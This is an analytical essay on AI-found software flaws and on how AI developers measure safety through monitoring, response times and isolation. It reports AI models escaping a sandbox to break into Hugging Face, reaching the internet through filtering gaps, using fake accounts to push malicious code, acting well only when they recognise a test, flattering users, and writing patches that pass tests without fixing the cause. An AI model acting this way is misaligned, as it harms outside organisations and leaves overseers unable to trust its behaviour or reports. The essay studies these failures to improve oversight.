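AI models have recently become very good at finding software flaws, which has made the gap between finding and fixing them much easier to see. Publicly recorded flaws receive an identifier called a CVE. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November, or about 299 a day, compared with 48,196 in all of 2025, or 132 a day.

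The danger has probably not doubled. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. If about half of 2025's CVEs appeared in the first half of that year, the number published rose by nearly 50%, while the number known to be newly exploited rose by perhaps 10%. Of 1,061 flaws found by AI, 14 were exploited, about the same rate as for other flaws. Exploitation can take time to detect, and much of the surge came after June, so these figures may worsen.

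The AI developer Anthropic runs the best-documented search. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports its findings to the programmers who maintain each project, and lists them in a public ledger. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Most of the rest were duplicates or findings Anthropic had withdrawn. Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September.

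Anthropic's own count of fixes is much higher, with 629 flaws patched by maintainers by the same date (Anthropic, 2026, dashboard). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are the flaws among those 629 that are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Details of a flaw appear in the ledger only after a waiting period, so a patched flaw may not yet have that status. Earlier figures come from Openwall (2026), a security site that quoted the dashboard in May, and from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

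| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | not given |
| Early September | about 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

Garrity is probably wrong that fixes have stalled, because by Anthropic's count maintainers patched about 208 flaws between September and November, not 15. But he is right about the backlog, which grew from about 1,500 reported flaws without a patch in May to nearly 4,500 in November. At the average pace of patching over that period, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

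Not every report needs a patch. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer was unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without that review. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to assess nine. Garrity found that, among flaws that both Anthropic's model and a maintainer had rated, the model rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

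Anthropic's own figures suggest that checking is the bottleneck. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company said it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Its new service sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service's page, Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says the service is for those that can keep up. It also calls the number of patches a slow but more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

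The ledger also omits fixes that Glasswing's partners make to their own products. Anthropic said in an early update that Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies employ people to write patches, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has some stake in the argument that counts like Anthropic's need outside interpretation.

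None of this shows that anyone moved money from fixing flaws to finding them. AI made flaws easier to find, and the number of people able to check and repair the results didn't grow to match. AI may eventually do much of the repair as well. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two 2026 models to patch six serious and complex flaws under a range of conditions. Both had low success rates. They often protected only some of the vulnerable paths through the code, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine flaws, and newer models may do better, but the failures are a reason not to count each patch as a hazard removed.

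Many of the flaws in the ledger belong to the class that Android has been eliminating. Of the 95 CVEs listed on Anthropic's dashboard, 65 are out-of-bounds or use-after-free errors. The sample is not representative, since it includes only published flaws and many of the projects use C or C++. Rust would not have prevented all of them, since one was in Firecracker, which is written in Rust. But for a project that keeps adding C code, AI search has the same effect as the faster repair in the example above, and only to the extent that maintainers can keep up. Delaying repairs has also become riskier. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people are finding the same flaws independently, and some of them may be attackers.

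## AI developers' published figures: what they measure about safety

Many of the models that AI developers monitor work as agents, which run commands, write files and use other software with little supervision. When monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, staff decide whether to stop the agent. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic published many figures about this work in 2026, mostly after their models had entered computer systems without permission.

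### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep the models off the internet. The models got out, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of the risk, and that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

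According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged messages and reached the internet through a shared internal service for installing software. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in an August investigation that about 1,200 agents had communicated this way and about 700 had joined the attack. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

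At the time, OpenAI was mainly monitoring the models its staff used for everyday work and those in its most advanced training runs. The break-in happened during an evaluation. If OpenAI had been reporting how fast staff answered alerts, the figure could have looked excellent until the day the service failed, because it would have covered only the work OpenAI was monitoring.

The changes that followed were largely structural. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it now required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model. It had also reconfigured its systems to remove shared services that might be vulnerable, and designed its network controls so that one compromised service would not by itself open a route to the internet. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it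 was training its most advanced models with no live internet access. 日本時事新聞 lists three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet.

All this is evidence against drift at OpenAI, at least after an emergency. The company says it can't yet rely on alignment (training models to behave as their developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so it puts isolation first. In August it kept a significant number of training runs and tests paused until they could move to the stricter environment. But companies find money for structural work more easily after an accident than before one, so the changes are weak evidence of how OpenAI divided its spending until July.

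### Thirty minutes and 35 seconds

The August announcement also set two time limits. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. If a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says that a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in time, which makes an instruction to staff sound like an automatic cut-off.

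In November OpenAI added a third limit. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all the company's research with running models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene".

An incident on 20 September, between the two announcements, shows how these limits relate to the time a model actually has. An agent in training found a gap in the sandbox's network filtering and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

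| Stage | OpenAI's limit | On 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| From monitoring surfacing the activity to an alert | 30 minutes | Alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query |
| From a top-priority alert to a pause, unless staff can clear it | 30 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| From the decision to stop to the end of the model's output | 35 seconds (since November) | Part of the 2.5 hours |

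OpenAI comfortably met its target for alerts, and someone acknowledged the alert three minutes after it arrived. A quarterly report with only those two figures would have suggested success. But OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and staff had to end it by hand instead. If this was a top-priority alert, as a model's escape to the internet presumably would be, they exceeded the time limit by about two hours.

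How much time the 35-second system would have saved depends on how staff spent the 2.5 hours. It could have saved nearly all of that time if they decided early and then struggled to stop the run, but it would have saved almost none if they needed most of the time to decide. The table does not give separate times for deciding and for stopping the run.

OpenAI is now trying to remove the 35-second delay that arises because its systems briefly store permission checks. That would shorten a 2.5-hour delay by 0.4%. The saving matters more if no person has to decide whether to stop a job, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If detection took 12 minutes, as it did in September, the 35 seconds would make up about 5% of the total. Most of the time left to save is in detection, but the 30-minute target gives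 little incentive to speed that up because its clock starts only once monitoring has surfaced the activity.

Minutes matter more with agents than with human intruders because there can be so many agents. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, together they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 720,000 in 12 minutes.

Control Room is a response tool, but OpenAI designed it to rely less on people. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher remembered to build a stop function into a particular program. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. In the terms of California's refinery regulation, it is an active safeguard, similar in design to the opioid pump that pauses itself. The 35-second figure measures how fast it acts, not how often it stops harmless work or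 how much harmful behaviour never triggers it. Those two quantities probably matter more.

The September incident is also a good reason to fund response work. Monitoring found a hole in a structural barrier within minutes. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. Response work that helps structural work in this way deserves a stronger reward, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

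### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a model) that it covers. This is the closest thing to a spending figure in the August announcement, but it is not the share of OpenAI's total compute that goes to safety. That share depends on how much inference OpenAI monitors, which the company did not disclose, according to The Next Web. Monitoring a tenth of all inference would add 2% to total inference compute, and monitoring half would add 10%.

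A high monitoring overhead doesn't mean the monitoring is good. A more efficient detector that caught just as much would lower the overhead, but so would a detector that caught less.

Alongside the 20% figure, OpenAI said that securing its research environments had taken substantial engineering work and had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no amount. Every figure in the announcement for a safeguard's speed or use of resources is about monitoring, so readers can't compare the resources that monitoring and isolation require. One likely reason is that a computer can meter the compute used for monitoring, whereas the burden of isolation is spread over engineers' time and postponed experiments.

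OpenAI could have counted the isolation work. It said that "some" training and evaluations of Astra, its next major model, met the new requirements and that many other workloads remained paused. It must have known roughly how many workloads were paused. The percentage of work moved to the stricter environment would have been as easy to understand as a 30-minute alert, though publishing it would also have shown competitors how much of OpenAI's research was at a standstill.

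### Anthropic's transcript counts

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic noticed them in August only while collecting material to share with METR.

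The first scan could therefore have covered 100% of the transcripts on Anthropic's list and still missed one of the four incidents. Coverage is a percentage of the activity the company knows it should monitor, and the most dangerous activity may fall outside that. Anthropic took about seven months to find the fourth incident, which dated from January, and an outside review seems to have prompted the discovery as much as monitoring did.

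Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to security. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then read. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Reviewing the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model. But the model it used was Claude, whose own behavior was under review, and a model may miss in a transcript the same things it misses while acting. The search found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search.

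All four incidents had the same structural cause. A misconfiguration connected tests built by one outside partner to the open internet, although Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no connection. A network boundary that made the connection impossible would have prevented all four incidents, so there would have been none to scan for.

Anthropic had a bigger gap in coverage elsewhere. It uses classifiers, programs that sort text, to block any conversation that might help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. During those eleven months, Anthropic could have published an accurate block rate for its public products without revealing the problem. Any figure for blocked actions calls for caution,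 because it can fall when people stop asking for dangerous things, when the filter gets worse, or when some of the traffic never passes through it.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

The contractor figure comes from a 186-page risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August. In it, Anthropic also rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. According to The Next Web, most press coverage led with the one-word rating, though the site's own reporter thought the missing filters were more serious.

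METR reviewed the section of the report that the rating was based on. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

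If the risk is low because models have limited ability, a year without a catastrophe is no evidence that fast alerts prevented one, which affects how to interpret every monitoring figure from the same period. The protection will also weaken as models improve. In this report's terms, limited ability is neither a response nor a structural fix, because no safety spending produced it and Anthropic is spending heavily to make its models more capable.

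METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could judge how well Anthropic had argued its case but couldn't independently check how the models behaved. METR described the review as relatively lightweight. It gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact the review, but Anthropic made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That argument depends on good measurements of ability, which are getting harder to make. By February, most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work on their own had become too easy to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a judgement about AI's capacity to automate research that rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly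 chosen people all agreed, as many as 17% of their colleagues could disagree.

Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring and found weaknesses. Jurkovic and colleagues, also outsiders, inferred weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring from examples missing from the public version of the company's report.

### When a better test score means less risk

In August 2026 the result of a safety evaluation led OpenAI to make structural changes. The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, is "Critical". For computer attacks, this level includes the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached this level. It then required its strictest isolation for all work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the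 model with tools. The result and the Hugging Face break-in together also led OpenAI to stop one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and to put its largest planned training run on hold.

The link between score and action is weak. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but that the commitment is voluntary. When Astra came close to the threshold, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. It had a reasonable case for the revision, since much of the text dated from 2023, but the commitment is less binding if OpenAI can change what a score requires as the results come in.

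Tests of good behaviour are harder to interpret than tests of dangerous ability, on which a higher score means more danger. One reason is that scores on many popular safety tests rise closely with models' general ability, as *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found. A test of truthfulness, for instance, gets easier for a model that knows more. A developer could therefore report better safety scores every year just by building more capable models.

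Greater ability also raises the harm a model can do when it misbehaves. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one in tests but could do three times as much damage each time. Its score would be much better, but the expected harm would be 50% higher. Ren and colleagues studied models that are now old, and scores on some of the tests they examined did not correlate with ability, so their result is a reason to check each test individually rather than judge them all together.

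Models that can recognise a test create another problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network that had real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Nine of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The exercise was unusual and the model lacked its usual security safeguards, so this rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

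Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which might be better training or the newer models' awareness of being tested.

The same drop in a model's misbehaviour score can come from better behaviour or from the model recognising when it is being tested. Suppose an old model misbehaves 20% of the time, both in tests and in real work. Training might cut that to 2% everywhere. Or the new model might recognise nine tests in ten and behave perfectly in those, while still misbehaving 20% of the time whenever it believes the situation is real. Its test score would also be 2% (0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 20%), but its behaviour in real work would not have changed. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that this kind of awareness "may be more prevalent than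 we believe".

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a test overstate the danger. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, Claude had been told that everything around it was simulated. A model that believes this may attack a system it would have left alone had it known the system was real. The size and direction of the bias are therefore unknown.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and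 it relied on the favourable figures despite the testers' concerns.

This is the clearest case of an AI developer putting a metric ahead of expert judgement. It is a mild case because OpenAI could reverse the decision quickly, and expert testers must sometimes have vague doubts about models that turn out to be fine. OpenAI concluded that its decision was wrong and said it would give expert judgement more weight.

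### Deadlines and kill switches

Governments create part of the demand for response metrics. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives large developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. In the European Union, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The 2025 code sets deadlines for a first report of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health.

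These deadlines are useful because other companies may have the same weakness and need to know about it. But they run from when a developer becomes aware of an incident. Under such a rule, the deadline for reporting Anthropic's January incident would have been counted from August. A developer with poor monitoring has fewer deadlines to meet than one with good monitoring, so a perfect record of prompt reports could mean that the company is diligent or that it notices very little.

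Besides requiring prompt incident reports, both laws require developers to explain in advance how they will manage the gravest risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's attempt to satisfy both laws. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. An official can easily check the date on an incident report, but would need METR's expertise, and probably more access than METR had, to judge the safeguards in a framework.

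Politicians have also asked for a faster way to stop models. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or shut down. On 18 September California's governor ordered state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Stan reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and a developer may not control all of them.

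Two months later, OpenAI had a switch and a figure in seconds for how fast it worked. The September incident had given the company a good engineering reason to build Control Room, whether or not it also wanted to please legislators. Political demand may still affect which figures a company publishes. A legislator who has called for a kill switch will want to know how fast it works, and none of these proposals covers how many routes to the internet a developer has removed.

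### The missing budget

None of these figures divides a developer's safety spending between response and structural work, so the claim that AI companies' spending drifts toward response is an inference. It rests on the theory, on what happened in other industries, and on OpenAI's habit of describing its monitoring with numbers and its isolation without them. The inference would be stronger if the isolation work had stalled while the monitoring grew, but at OpenAI both grew after July.

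The most useful record would show staff and compute for each kind of work over several years, starting before July 2026. As at Android, it would have to include engineering that the company may not label as safety, such as isolating a training run, which also protects trade secrets. Proposals to reserve a share of compute for safety would be meaningful only with similar accounts.

Developers could also publish how well their structural barriers hold, which refineries can hardly do. OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its own research environment. By the rule of three, if 300 independent attempts all failed, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 1%. An AI developer could run that many attempts in days. The attempts would not be fully independent, and the result would hold only for models about as capable as the ones that tried. A board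 would still learn more about the next break-in from this result than from the 35-second figure.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, is a step towards requiring such evidence. The company wants structured safety documentation before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. In these runs, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star". Its most precise public figures currently measure how quickly it can react.

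## Countermeasures: ways to fund and credit structural work

A board can review response times every quarter, but engineers who remove a hazard often have no comparable figure to show. Organisations can correct for this by finding a figure that reflects structural work, requiring the work, setting aside resources for it, or having experts judge it on its engineering merits. Industries have used most of these remedies for years but have rarely measured how well they work.

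### Counting controls instead of injuries

Serious injuries are rare, but the hazards that cause them are present every working day, and so are the controls. In a method called high-energy control assessment (HECA), an observer visits a crew and checks both. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, introduced it as an alternative to TRIR, the recordable injury rate. The observer lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, about that of a 50-kilogram load falling three metres. Above that level, the most likely result of contact is a death or serious injury. The score is

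HECA = successes / (successes + exposures)

where a success is a high-energy hazard with a direct control and an exposure is one without.

A direct control has to target the hazard, bring the energy below 1,500 joules when people install and use it properly, and work even if someone makes a mistake during the job. Training, signs and alertness therefore don't count, which makes a direct control very similar to a structural fix.

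In Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's example, a crew lifting a shelter over a pipe faced nine high-energy hazards. Five had direct controls, including nearby power lines that were switched off, for a score of 5/9, or 56%. The other four were the hanging load, its swing, the moving lifting machine and passing traffic. The observer thought hard barriers were the only feasible control for any of them. A manager could act on this finding immediately, but can rarely do that with an injury rate.

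The score can also become precise quickly. A company that makes 100 safety observations a month could collect more than 1,000 assessments a year. If those assessments were independent, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Assessments of the same crew are not independent, so the real margin would be wider, but still far narrower than a typical contractor's margin on TRIR.

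However, the formula gives no credit for eliminating a hazard. If the crew moved the job away from the power lines, a controlled hazard would disappear and the score would fall from 5/9 to 4/8, or 50%. Rerouting the traffic instead would raise the score to 5/8 (63%), but putting up a barrier against the traffic would raise it to 6/9 (67%). A manager paid on the score would prefer barriers to elimination, which reverses the hierarchy of controls. Reporting the number of exposures beside the percentage would remove most of this incentive, since rerouting the traffic and putting up a barrier both cut the exposures from four to three.

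When Oguz Erkal and Hallowell introduced the method, nobody had tested whether a better score predicts fewer deaths. They warn against using scores to compare businesses, because that would give people a reason to manipulate them. This advice is sensible, but it leaves clients with no replacement for TRIR when they choose a contractor.

Someone watching a crew would also miss corrosion inside a pipe or a relief system that is too small. Refineries use process-safety indicators for such hazards. After the Texas City explosion, the Chemical Safety Board called for a common set, and the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010. The top two of its four tiers count larger and smaller releases of dangerous material. The third counts challenges to safety systems, such as running equipment outside its safe limits, and the fourth tracks upkeep, such as overdue inspections. At Texas City,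 the third tier could have recorded the many startups in the years before the explosion in which liquid rose above the range of the tower's gauge. But plants set many of their own limits, so figures from the lower tiers are hard to compare between sites. A company can also ignore them, as BP did with similar figures.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a high-energy hazard is a dangerous permission, such as access to the internet, passwords for other systems or the files that contain a model. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies list their AI systems' permissions, which they consider one of the most feasible ways to start tracking oversight. For each dangerous permission, a developer could then record whether a barrier would hold if the model tried to get past it while nobody was watching. Such a list would already be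 useful, because Anthropic's August risk report describes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The list would have to record what testers found rather than what the company intended. HECA treats a control as absent unless someone has installed and verified it. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons would have failed that check for contractors' conversations. The company had not noticed this gap earlier, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

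### Requiring strong actions

The audits found that hospitals mostly respond to harm with weak corrective actions such as training and reminders. An accreditor can ask for stronger ones. Guidance in the Joint Commission's *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016) calls for at least one stronger or intermediate action for each root cause, with weaker ones as stopgaps until the stronger ones are ready.

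The template in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* recommends one strong or intermediate action for each analysis, not for each root cause. A team that found four root causes could satisfy it with one such action and three reminders. Both versions of the rule accept intermediate actions, which in the Australian audits included reviewing an existing policy. About half of all actions in those audits were already intermediate, so the rule might have changed little. A stricter rule would require a strong action or a written explanation of why none was feasible.

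The best evidence that hospitals can do better comes from a system of seven hospitals in Virginia. *Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action* (Wolf, Gorman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system rebuilt its investigations in September 2018. Fifteen staff spent three days working out who should do what after a serious event. The system then wrote its own guidebook and trained its safety staff with practice cases. Senior leaders heard about events early so they could help find time and money. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape the design of equipment and work, took part throughout.

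Four raters then judged the strength of every action without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events analysed | 44 | 13 |
| Events with at least one strong action | 19 (43%) | 9 (69%) |
| Events with two or more strong actions | 3 (7%) | 7 (54%) |

With so few events, chance could explain the rise in events with at least one strong action (p = 0.12 by Fisher's exact test), but it is a poor explanation for the rise in events with two or more (p < 0.001 by the same test). But the study had no comparison group, and the hospitals changed so much at once that its results can't show how much the human-factors specialists contributed. The system was also unusual in that 43% of its events led to a strong action even before the change, compared with at most 28% in the earlier audits.

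Wolf and colleagues did not check whether every action was still in place or whether similar events had happened again. So the study shows that a hospital can change what its investigators propose and carry out, but not that patients were safer.

Ratings can also become more generous. After an incident with a ventilator, the raters classed as strong both mounting the ventilator permanently on a wall and putting alarms that detect magnetic fields on portable equipment. The wall mount is plainly structural, but an alarm works only if someone reacts to it, and a copy of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* lists adding audible alarms among the weaker actions. If a hospital has to produce strong actions, its staff have a reason to stretch the definition.

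Sometimes no strong action exists. When a new employee at one of the Virginia hospitals failed to recognise that a patient was deteriorating, the team struggled to find anything better than education and mentoring. Follow-up can be used more widely. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an association of hospital risk managers, recommends a meeting within 60 days to deal with incomplete actions, then checks that people have kept to the plan for 12–18 months.

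AI developers could adopt the same rule for their incidents. After Anthropic's four break-ins, telling the model more clearly which systems were real would have been a weak action, while cutting the tests off from the internet would have been a strong one. Extra monitoring is a reasonable temporary measure, but it should have an end date, because it will produce a steady supply of alerts and response times that managers may take as evidence that the problem is under control.

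### Reserving compute and staff

A company can also promise a fixed share of its resources to safety before assigning them to more urgent work. This would interrupt the capability trap, in which a team always cuts time for improvement first.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it didn't include compute acquired later. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, the pledge would have been about 4% of all the compute the company used over the four years.

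The team seems not to have received even that much. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for compute. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. No outsider could check how much compute the team received, and a shortfall had no automatic consequences.

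Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines what a reserved share could achieve if a regulator could enforce it. In his model, a developer divides its compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so that x + s + i = 1. Capability research brings more dangerous models sooner. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the danger at every later moment:

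hazard = (danger at the current level of capability and speed) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, since e^(−0.69) is about one half. Knowledge grows in proportion to

y(s) = ½ + ½√(s / 5%)

Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for instance by studying models already in use, and the other half has diminishing returns, so tripling the safety share from 5% to 15% speeds up learning by only 37%.

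The baseline gives 50% of compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The 5% is an assumption, though Anthropic's safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. Gan also assumes that development at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a catastrophic loss of control. He takes this judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. He then asks how far a regulator could reduce the risk if customers could lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in that period.

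| Rule | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

The added safety work in the table uses only compute that would otherwise serve customers, so capability research stays on schedule. Spending early works better because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and compute is scarcer. A constant share is simpler to promise, but in this scenario it reduces risk by five to seven percentage points less than spending early.

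Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works loses very little. In ten of the 13 possibilities he considers for how that research might work, safety work doesn't also advance capability, and the best fixed share comes within 0.28 percentage points of the constant share that a fully informed regulator would choose. This comparison covers only constant shares, so it doesn't cancel the advantage of spending early. If safety work does advance capability, not knowing that can make the result about five or six points worse at the same service budget.

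Compute for safety can also come from capability research. That slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also delays better models for customers. In the baseline, capability research is the better source when it uses more than 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that went to free users and internal work, so the research share could be below 64%. If it is above 64%, slowing capability research is the better option in the model.

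The model leaves out the problems that made OpenAI's pledge fail. It assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses compute and can enforce the allocation, and that the developer has no aims of its own. Gan acknowledges that telling safety research from capability research is harder than observing compute.

The model also includes only one kind of safety research, so it can't show whether spending within the reserved share would drift toward response measures. A developer could meet a quota by running more monitoring, without isolating a single training run. Because the share would be another easily counted metric, replacing an inefficient monitor with a more efficient one would look like a cut in safety spending.

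Much structural work needs reserved engineering time rather than reserved compute. Isolating a training run, for example, mostly takes engineers' time and delays experiments. A developer might protect that work better by assigning named engineers to it and requiring an executive's signature to reassign them to handling alerts. It would then be useful to show the board how many hours executives had diverted.

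### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can give structural work credit early, because an engineer can cite a calculation or a test instead of waiting years to show that accidents didn't occur. Writing one also requires people to explain how their safeguards work together. Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000, but if they all depend on a service that fails one time in ten, they fail together at least that often. A reviewer who asked how isolated OpenAI's agents were from each other might have noticed the shared service behind the Hugging Face break-in.

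Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people in 1988. The requirement covered the whole industry and came with other reforms, so no clean comparison shows how many accidents it prevented.

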